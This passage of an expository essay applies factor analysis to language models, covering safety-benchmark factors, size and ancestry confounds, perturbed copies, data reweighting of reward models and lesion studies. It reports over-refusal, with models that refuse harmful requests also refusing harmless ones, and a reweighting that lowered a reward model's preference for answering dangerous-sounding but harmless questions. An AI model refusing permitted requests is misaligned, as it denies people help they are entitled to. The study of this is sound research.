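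The safety study gives stronger evidence against a single factor, because scores on some of its benchmarks are negatively correlated. One factor fitted badly and accounted for 47% of the variance, while two accounted for 69% and three for 77%. The first of the three, refusal strictness, contrasted benchmarks of harmful requests with a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of score were negatively correlated, at −0.77 to −0.67. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost uncorrelated with the first. The third, contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, so it would look less distinct after a rotation that kept the factors uncorrelated.

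Those percentages refer to eight ability scores per model, not to the 5,000 questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first used item response theory to reduce each of eight benchmarks to one ability per model, then ran the factor analysis on those abilities for the 134 models with complete scores. With only eight variables, some factors are poorly determined. For example, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.58 define the contextual harm factor. If they load on it equally and no other benchmark adds information about it, two equally valid sets of scores for that factor can correlate as low as 0.47.

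Reducing a benchmark to one ability can also hide factors inside it. One of the eight was HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines its individual questions and favors a model with three abilities, one each for standard requests, requests with context, and requests about copyrighted material. Averaging all closing brackets into one score before the factor analysis would lose distinctions in the same way.

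### Size, training and ancestry

Size is the obvious candidate to explain a general factor across models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's number of weights.

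We can estimate how much size contributes. If size accounts for a share s of the variance in every score, and affects all of them in the same direction, removing it changes a correlation r to

(r − s) / (1 − s)

For 0.64 to fall to 0.48, s must be about 0.31. This agrees reasonably well with the individual tasks, where size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance. Size still leaves a good deal unexplained, since the largest eigenvalue dropped from 11.70 to 9.34, which is still 49% of the total variance. Part of this could reflect the amount and quality of the training data, which the number of weights does not measure.

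Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in these tables was a stand-in for model size, and fitted four statistical models to test this. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In a model that included size and also converted the scores to a logistic scale, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the logistic scale alone gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference.

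The logistic scale stretches differences near the top and bottom of a test. A rise from 50% to 60% correct and a rise from 90% to 93% are both about 0.4 in log odds, although the first is more than three times as large in percentage points. Token losses have a similar limit, since a loss cannot fall below zero. An analyst who finds a general factor in token losses should check that it still appears on a different scale.

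Shared training data can produce a general factor even among models of the same size. Most developers train on similar collections of web text, so models whose training stopped at different points would differ on nearly everything at once, as the checkpoints of a single network do. Leaked test questions could add to this, because a model trained on the answers to several benchmarks would do well on all of them.

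The problem is worse because many public models are modified versions of others. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of models on the leaderboard that Kearns used come from a small set of base models. Models derived from a strong base model tend to do well on everything. Shared ancestry also means that the table has fewer independent examinees than rows. Suppose the 4,395 models formed 64 equal families, and family membership accounted for half of the variance in each score. The table would then give only as much information about the correlation between two unrelated scores as about 245 independent models would.

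Near-duplicate models are unlikely to fully explain the general factor, though. Kearns describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a leaderboard set, reducing it from 3,862 to 591, and still found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. The 65 models in the 163-task study came from 26 organizations, and their first factor was just as strong.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tests more directly for the effect of a model's origin. If a question measures only refusal, two models with the same estimated ability should have the same chance of passing it, whichever company made them. A question that OpenAI's models pass more often than equally able models from Anthropic must also measure something else. The same test would work on a factor derived from token losses, comparing model families instead of companies.

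A shared factor can reflect a habit of answering rather than an ability. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, on subjects from empathy to mindfulness. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores. It partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers were.

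### Differences between models and within one

Differences in size, training and ancestry make skills correlate across models, whether or not those skills share anything inside a model. Psychologists face the same problem with people. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Speed and accuracy therefore correlate positively across typists, and a factor analysis of many typists would find a general typing ability but miss the trade-off within each person.

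This difficulty underlies Hood's point that a model of how people differ contains no information about the processes in any one person's head. With perturbed copies, an experimenter can calculate both kinds of correlation from the same items and compare them, which is hard to do with people.

Take four models and two skills, predicting closing brackets and predicting dates. The models' average losses are:

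| Model | Loss on brackets | Loss on dates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Across the four models, losses on the two skills have a correlation of 0.6. Models A and B are better than C and D at both skills, perhaps because they trained on more text. A single factor with a loading of 0.77 on each skill reproduces the correlation.

Now suppose that the two skills use separate weights in every model. The experimenter makes four perturbed copies of each model, one for each combination of raising or lowering the two losses by 0.1. The copies of model A have losses of (1.1, 1.3), (1.1, 1.1), (0.9, 1.3) and (0.9, 1.1). The correlation between the two losses is exactly 0 among these copies, and also among the copies of B, C or D. The two losses therefore share a common factor across the models but not among the copies of any one model.

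Pooling all 16 copies gives a third answer. The total covariance is the sum of two parts:

Cov(x, y) = covariance between the models' averages + average covariance within models

In the example, the pooled covariance is 0.03 between models plus 0 within them, or 0.03. Each loss has a variance of 0.05 between models and 0.01 within them, or 0.06 in total, so the pooled correlation is 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5. An analyst who pooled the copies of several models to get a larger table would mostly rediscover the differences between the models. Subtracting each model's average before pooling would prevent this.

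Testing separate models can also fail to reveal a mechanism that two skills share. If the bracket losses stay the same but the four models' losses on dates are 1.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the correlation across models is 0. If both skills depend on the same weights, so that each perturbation raises or lowers the two losses together, the correlation within every model is 1.

Even the average covariance within models can mislead if the models are organized differently. If the two losses rise together in half the models and move in opposite directions in the other half, the average may be zero even though the covariance is not zero in any single model. Factors found in one network therefore may not hold in others. *Structural Inference* offers some evidence that they can, since the component related to induction reappeared in all four of its retrained transformers.

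### What each kind of examinee can answer

Factors across models are useful for choosing benchmarks and predicting scores. Using a few shared abilities from the 163-task collection, Krumdick and colleagues predicted how new models would do on 112 tasks those models had not yet attempted. Predictions based on a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Such predictions work even if the abilities correspond to nothing inside the models, as long as future models differ in roughly the same ways as past ones.

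Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense, because companies may release only the models that test well and because the models change so quickly. A factor that separated models in 2023 may vary little among newer ones.

Perturbed copies are useful for studying a single network, such as finding which predictions depend on the same weights. A survey of separate models includes weak ones, so it can show which skills the weak models lack. It can also detect a skill that small perturbations would miss because strong models store it redundantly.

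An experimenter can keep sampling perturbed copies, but the number of separate models available to test is limited. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed how much this matters by splitting their models into two halves. On one benchmark, they picked the 25 questions that discriminated best in the first half, and these kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Statistical assumptions that pulled extreme estimates back towards typical values raised this to 68%.

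Token losses add another complication because models from different developers often divide text into tokens differently, so the same word may be one item for one model and two for another. A family of models that share a vocabulary avoids this problem, but its members share a developer and usually their training data.

None of these studies gave the same items to both separate models and perturbed copies of one model. Burnell and colleagues suggested something similar, testing versions of models with parts removed, but they wanted to enlarge their sample. Putting those versions in the same table as separate models would make it harder to distinguish differences between models from differences caused by removing parts.

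A proper comparison would score three separate groups of models on the same tokens. The first could be 200 small transformers with the same size, vocabulary and training text, differing only in their random starting weights. The second could be 200 models that vary in size and amount of training, and the third would be perturbed copies of one network from the first group. Training artificial crowds of 1,000 networks was already feasible in 2019, so this experiment should be feasible too. With 200 independent models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from zero.

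If scores on brackets and dates correlated only among the models of mixed sizes, the likely cause would be differences in size or training. If they correlated among the perturbed copies but not among the retrained networks, the two tasks might happen to share weights in that one network, or the correlation might depend on the chosen β and γ. A factor with similar loadings in all three tables would be harder to dismiss, because each table has a different source of variation.

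## Changing the data or the weights to test a factor

A factor can recur in several populations and still not correspond to a single mechanism, because thousands of scattered weights can produce the same covariances as one compact mechanism. An experimenter can learn more by changing the data or the weights and measuring how the losses change. If a factor for closing brackets corresponds to a single mechanism, damaging that mechanism should raise the losses on closing brackets, roughly in proportion to their loadings, without raising the losses on tokens that do not load on the factor.

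Psychologists call the two halves of this prediction convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity means that it does not agree too closely with tests of different traits. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a test needs both. For a bracket factor, convergent evidence would be that the network also gets worse at bracket items the analyst had set aside, and discriminant evidence would be that it does not get worse at dates and verbs. Convergent evidence is easier to obtain, because almost any serious damage to a network makes it worse at brackets.

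### What small changes in the data leave open

Suppose an experimenter gives each token j in some set an extra weight ρⱼ in training. In a factor model with uncorrelated factors, the fluctuation–dissipation identity then gives, for the expected loss on any other token i,

change in loss i = −β λᵢ · (Σⱼ ρⱼ λⱼ)

where λᵢ is token i's row of loadings. Rotating the factors does not change these products, so it does not change the prediction either.

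In the earlier example of three brackets and three numerals, adding a weight of 1 to two of the brackets should lower the loss on the third by 1.28β and leave the losses on the numerals unchanged. This prediction follows from both the table with one factor for each kind of token and the table with a general factor and a contrast. An analyst who believed in the general factor could instead add weight to all six tokens, see all six losses fall, and take that as confirmation.

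Small changes in the data therefore test the covariances but not the choice of axes. Learning about the axes requires a change that is large enough to alter what the network learns, or one that acts on particular parts of the network.

### Choosing data to change a circuit

Patterning starts from a desired change in a network and calculates the training data that should produce it. Let χ be a susceptibility matrix with a row for each measured property of the network, such as the state of one attention head, and a column for each token. Leaving out constants, a small change dh in the data changes the properties by dμ = χ dh. There are usually far more tokens than properties, so many changes in the data would reach the same target. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse χ† selects the smallest one:

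dh = χ† dμ

Elliott and Murfet explain the calculation using the singular value decomposition, which pairs each pattern across tokens, vₖ, with a pattern across properties, uₖ, and gives each pair a strength σₖ. The solution is then

dh = Σₖ [(uₖ · dμ) / σₖ] vₖ

Dividing by σₖ means weak patterns need large changes in the data. In the small language model that *Patterning* examines, the first component accounts for 95.75% of the variance and the fifth for 0.24%. Producing the same response along the fifth component would take a data change about 20 times as large as along the first. Errors in weak patterns grow by the same factor, so Elliott and Murfet recommend truncating or regularizing the pseudo-inverse.

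The main experiment used the two-layer transformer whose second component had picked out the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet retrained the network from scratch, weighting each token's loss according to its score on that component. Tokens scoring below −2 mostly complete induction patterns, and they multiplied the losses of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens scoring above 0 kept their normal weight, and those in between received intermediate weights. They trained four networks at each setting.

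With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right tokens. Networks with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

This is useful convergent evidence, because a component measured in one network predicted what happened when others were trained from scratch. But removing most repeated sequences from the training signal would be expected to impair the skill of continuing them. *Patterning* reports no control that reweights tokens along another component or selects repeated pairs by a simple rule. The word endings at the component's other end also kept their normal weight, so the experiment tested one group of tokens more than the whole axis.

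An axis can be far from the true direction and still pass such a test. Suppose the chosen component lies 30 degrees from the true direction for induction, tilted towards another skill. A change along this component would still have 87% (cos 30°) of the intended effect on induction, but its effect on the other skill would be 50% (sin 30°) of the total change. A misplaced axis therefore alters the side effects much more than the intended effect.

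This experiment had noticeable side effects. A multiplier of 0 reduced susceptibilities to induction patterns by about a factor of ten, but it also somewhat changed susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Among the networks that Wang and Murfet compared on ordinary text, those with normal weights had the lowest loss and those with a multiplier of 0 had the highest. Even the networks trained more heavily on induction predicted ordinary text slightly worse than those with normal weights.

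A simpler intervention had more selective effects. Wang and Murfet chose it by inspecting the map of susceptibilities, without calculating a target. The map had a structure that ordered spaces by the length of the run of spaces before them, and collapsing runs of consecutive spaces in the training text disrupted this structure. The retrained network was slightly worse than the original on ordinary text but nearly as good on text without long runs of spaces, so the change mostly harmed performance on the intended tokens.

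### Choosing between two algorithms

*Patterning* also reports an experiment on a task with two known solutions. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Its answers on the omitted strings showed which method it had learned.

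Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training strings would affect the complexity of each solution, using the local learning coefficient to estimate complexity. In theory, training favours the less complex of two solutions that fit equally well. The strings that most increased the complexity of the nesting solution tended to be correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The strings expected to make the counting solution more complex often had numbers of opening and closing brackets that differed by two. Wang and Murfet then generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 networks on each modified dataset.

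Average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310 after training on the original data. It fell to 0.004 with the almost-nested strings, so nearly every network had learned to count, and it rose to 0.497 with the almost-equal strings. Because accuracy moved in opposite directions, the shifts are unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the data.

The explanation succeeded in only one of the two cases. As predicted, the almost-nested strings made the nesting solution more complex and hardly affected counting. The almost-equal strings should have made counting more complex, but they made both solutions simpler, nesting more than counting. This change still favoured nesting over counting, so an analyst who looked only at the retrained networks would have judged the prediction successful.

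### Removing a bias without naming a factor

An intervention can succeed without anyone naming the right factor, as long as the measured properties span the right subspace. When the rows of χ are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse solution is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ. Suppose an analyst replaces the measured properties with new combinations of them, using any invertible matrix A, and rewrites the target to match. Then

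(Aχ)ᵀ(AχχᵀAᵀ)⁻¹A dμ = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ

The A's cancel, so the calculation selects the same training data whether the rotation is orthogonal or oblique. With a regularized pseudo-inverse, this generally holds only for orthogonal rotations. The analyst still has to choose dμ, which specifies the desired change, but that choice does not depend on which factors are real.

*Patterning in Practice* applies this to reward models, whose scores for a chatbot's answers are used to train it. Reward models learn from pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other, and they often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers regardless of quality. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. The better answer is longer or more formatted in its Easy comparisons, the worse answer is in its Hard ones, and the styles match in its Normal ones.

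The researchers used the losses on these three groups as their measured properties and did not define a factor for length or formatting. They asked for a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses, calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and retrained a model with 9 billion weights. A second version used fifteen losses, separating the three groups within each of five subject areas. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

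| Reweighting | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Answer length only, one run | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

With three losses, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on Easy comparisons fell by nearly the same amount, and accuracy on Normal comparisons hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with the intervention changing the model's reliance on style while mostly preserving its judgement of substance. The length-only control, which matched the average size and spread of the patterning weights, overcorrected so far that the model did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. It also reduced performance on the separate benchmark much more, though a weaker length adjustment might have done better.

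Patterning had a serious side effect that the averages don't show. Some RM-Bench questions sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to answer them. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these questions fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people should prefer a long, useful answer to a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. The weights were negative for 27% of them, which the researchers implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and kept the improvement on Hard comparisons.

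In those pairs, length and willingness to answer were correlated, and three losses were too few to separate them. With fifteen losses, accuracy on the same questions fell by only 1.7 points. The extra losses helped by enlarging the subspace, and a better rotation within it was not needed.

SteerRM, which does target a specified factor, has had similar success. It identifies formatting features inside a reward model and suppresses them while the model runs. Its best reported gains on Hard comparisons were 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers chose the features using RM-Bench examples. These results come from different reward models, so the comparison is rough.

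The reweighting was too strong for the linear theory to guarantee its effects. The requested changes were about as large as the losses, and 5.3% of all pairs received negative weights. The researchers also chose the target and its strength by trying several settings on RM-Bench and consulting the separate benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. But the pattern recurred across five training runs. The same weights improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model and 13.6 points in a larger model of the same family, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Much of what the weights capture may therefore come from the training data and the model family rather than from one network's mechanism.

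### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long drawn conclusions about the mind from brain damage. If one patient can read but not name objects, reading might be easier and so survive more damage. A second patient who can name objects but not read rules that out, because if both abilities declined steadily with a single quantity of damage, the patient with more damage would do worse at both. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation.

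Factor analysis describes how abilities vary together across a whole population, whereas a double dissociation needs only two suitable cases. Both patterns can appear in the same data. Suppose the losses on brackets and dates are jointly Gaussian across 2,528 damaged networks, with a correlation of 0.6. About 55 networks would then be at least one standard deviation worse than average at brackets but no worse than average at dates, and about 55 would show the reverse. A factor analyst would find a common factor in these data, even though someone searching for extreme cases would find double dissociations.

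Crossed deficits also do not prove that each ability has its own module. Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network can produce such deficits without separate modules, according to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026).

Roll and colleagues damaged five language models with about a billion weights each. In each of 2,528 lesions, they set to zero 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They then gave the models a text-based version of a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Another language model checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition.

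Responses showed at least one symptom about as often after damage to the attention layers (56.8%) as after damage to the feed-forward layers (59.4%), which process each position separately. The mix of symptoms differed more reliably than this overall rate. Feed-forward damage tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and on symptoms that clinicians associate with speech sounds.

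Roll and colleagues checked whether the difference arose simply because feed-forward lesions were more severe. It remained when they accounted for the total number of symptoms, compared lesions with similar output length or symptom counts, or left out repetition and off-topic text. It also appeared in all five models and on 18 of 20 prompts. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that these controls do not perfectly match the lesions by their effect on the model.

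The difference was small, however. With each symptom's rate as one coordinate, the distance between the two profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesion removed a whole matrix. Both kinds of damage produced a broad range of symptoms and differed mainly in how often each symptom occurred, so the result falls short of a clean double dissociation.

Comparing the effects of damage at different depths tests convergent and discriminant validity more directly. Roll and colleagues recorded how often each symptom appeared after damage at each depth. These depth profiles had an average correlation of 0.52 for symptoms in the same clinical category and 0.23 for symptoms in different categories. This supports the categories overall, but some more than others. The profiles of fluency symptoms correlated with one another at only 0.30, only slightly above the average for symptoms in different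 categories.

The symptoms also did not form the syndromes that clinicians see in people. In texts that human experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in human responses, but only three did in model responses. A clinical category can describe what went wrong in a model's text without identifying a mechanism in the model.

Lesioning a single layer produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion weights. Symptoms appeared when several layers were damaged at once, and so did the earlier contrast between attention and feed-forward layers. If one small lesion has no detectable effect, it may therefore be only because other layers can compensate.

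### Errors on the same pictures

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared a damaged model with 88 stroke survivors on the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test. They damaged LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, by adding noise to one layer at a time. They used different amounts of noise and 50 random seeds, which produced about 37 million naming attempts. For each type of error, they asked whether the model and the patients made it on the same pictures.

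They stated their main prediction in advance. LLaVA chooses words by meaning but has no stage that assembles speech sounds. Its errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", should therefore occur on the same pictures as the patients' errors. The same should not hold for real words that only sound similar, such as "mat" for "cat", or for invented words unrelated to the target.

The rates of correct answers had a rank correlation of 0.50 across pictures. Five types of error had correlations between 0.32 and 0.44, while similar-sounding words and unrelated invented words had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. Error frequency does not explain the pattern, since errors of meaning were rarer than similar-sounding words but had a higher correlation.

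The boundary is less sharp than those figures suggest. The 95% interval for errors of meaning, 0.17 to 0.46, overlaps the interval for similar-sounding words, −0.04 to 0.26. The correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27 with noise in one particular layer. Invented words that resembled the target had a correlation of 0.35, although clinicians define them by sound. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for that category.

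These correlations, like those in Q technique, show only that the model and the patients have trouble with the same pictures. An unfamiliar object could be hard for each of them for a different reason. The correlation for correct answers was only 0.13 before any damage, so the noise mattered, although an undamaged model also makes fewer errors, which leaves less variation to correlate.

The same group tested how well the damage to a model can be inferred from its error profile. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles in Large Language Models* (2026), they applied 4,840 combinations of layer, amount and strength of noise, then trained a separate network to infer the combination from the model's responses. The network could estimate the amount and strength, but it could only narrow the layer down to a group of neighbouring layers. Applying the inferred damage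 to a fresh copy of the model still reproduced the damaged model's behaviour in 81.4% of cases. Damage in different layers can therefore cause much the same errors, so a matching error profile is weak evidence of which layer was damaged.

### Random changes that help

Not every random change to the weights does harm. Suppose an experimenter adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each weight. To a good approximation for small σ, the chance that this lowers the loss on a task is

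P = Φ(−σ tr(H) / (2‖g‖))

Here g and H are the gradient and curvature matrix of the task's loss, tr(H) is the total curvature over all directions, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. For a gradient of length 1 and a total curvature of 400, the chance of improvement is 42% when σ is 0.001, 16% when it is 0.005 and about 2% when it is 0.01. Improvements on single tasks should therefore be common very close to the trained weights and rare further out.

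When a network is at a minimum of its training loss, perturbed copies that improve on some tasks and get worse on others are evidence that tasks compete for weights. If every task used its own weights, each would be at its own minimum, and no small change could improve any of them. A small change can help one task only if that task's gradient is not zero, and since the gradients of all the tasks cancel at the minimum, the same change must hurt another task. In a network that has not finished training, a change might also improve every task at once.

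Random changes are also inefficient. In a network with a million weights, a step down a task's gradient would lower the task's loss about 1,000 times as much as a typical helpful random step of the same length, as long as the response stayed linear. An experimenter can use a gradient to target a factor too. The estimated factor score is a weighted sum of token losses, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the token losses' gradients, and moving the weights along that gradient should change the factor.

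That gradient could help an analyst choose a rotation. Suppose the gradient for a bracket factor lies in one attention head and the gradient for a numeral factor, of equal length, lies in another. If the factors were rotated into the general factor and the contrast, each gradient would be spread equally over both heads. The analyst could look for the rotation that confines each gradient to the fewest parts of the network, which is Thurstone's simple structure applied to weights instead of loadings. This approach assumes that heads are sensible units, but it yields a prediction that the loadings alone do not.

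To test it, the experimenter would switch off each head in turn and measure the losses on brackets and numerals left out of the factor analysis. Switching off the first head should mainly raise the losses on brackets, and the second those on numerals. To control for general damage, the experimenter would also switch off other heads that raise the average loss by the same amount. If both losses rose together whichever head was off, there would be no more reason to think the two-factor table describes the network's parts than to think the table with a general factor does.
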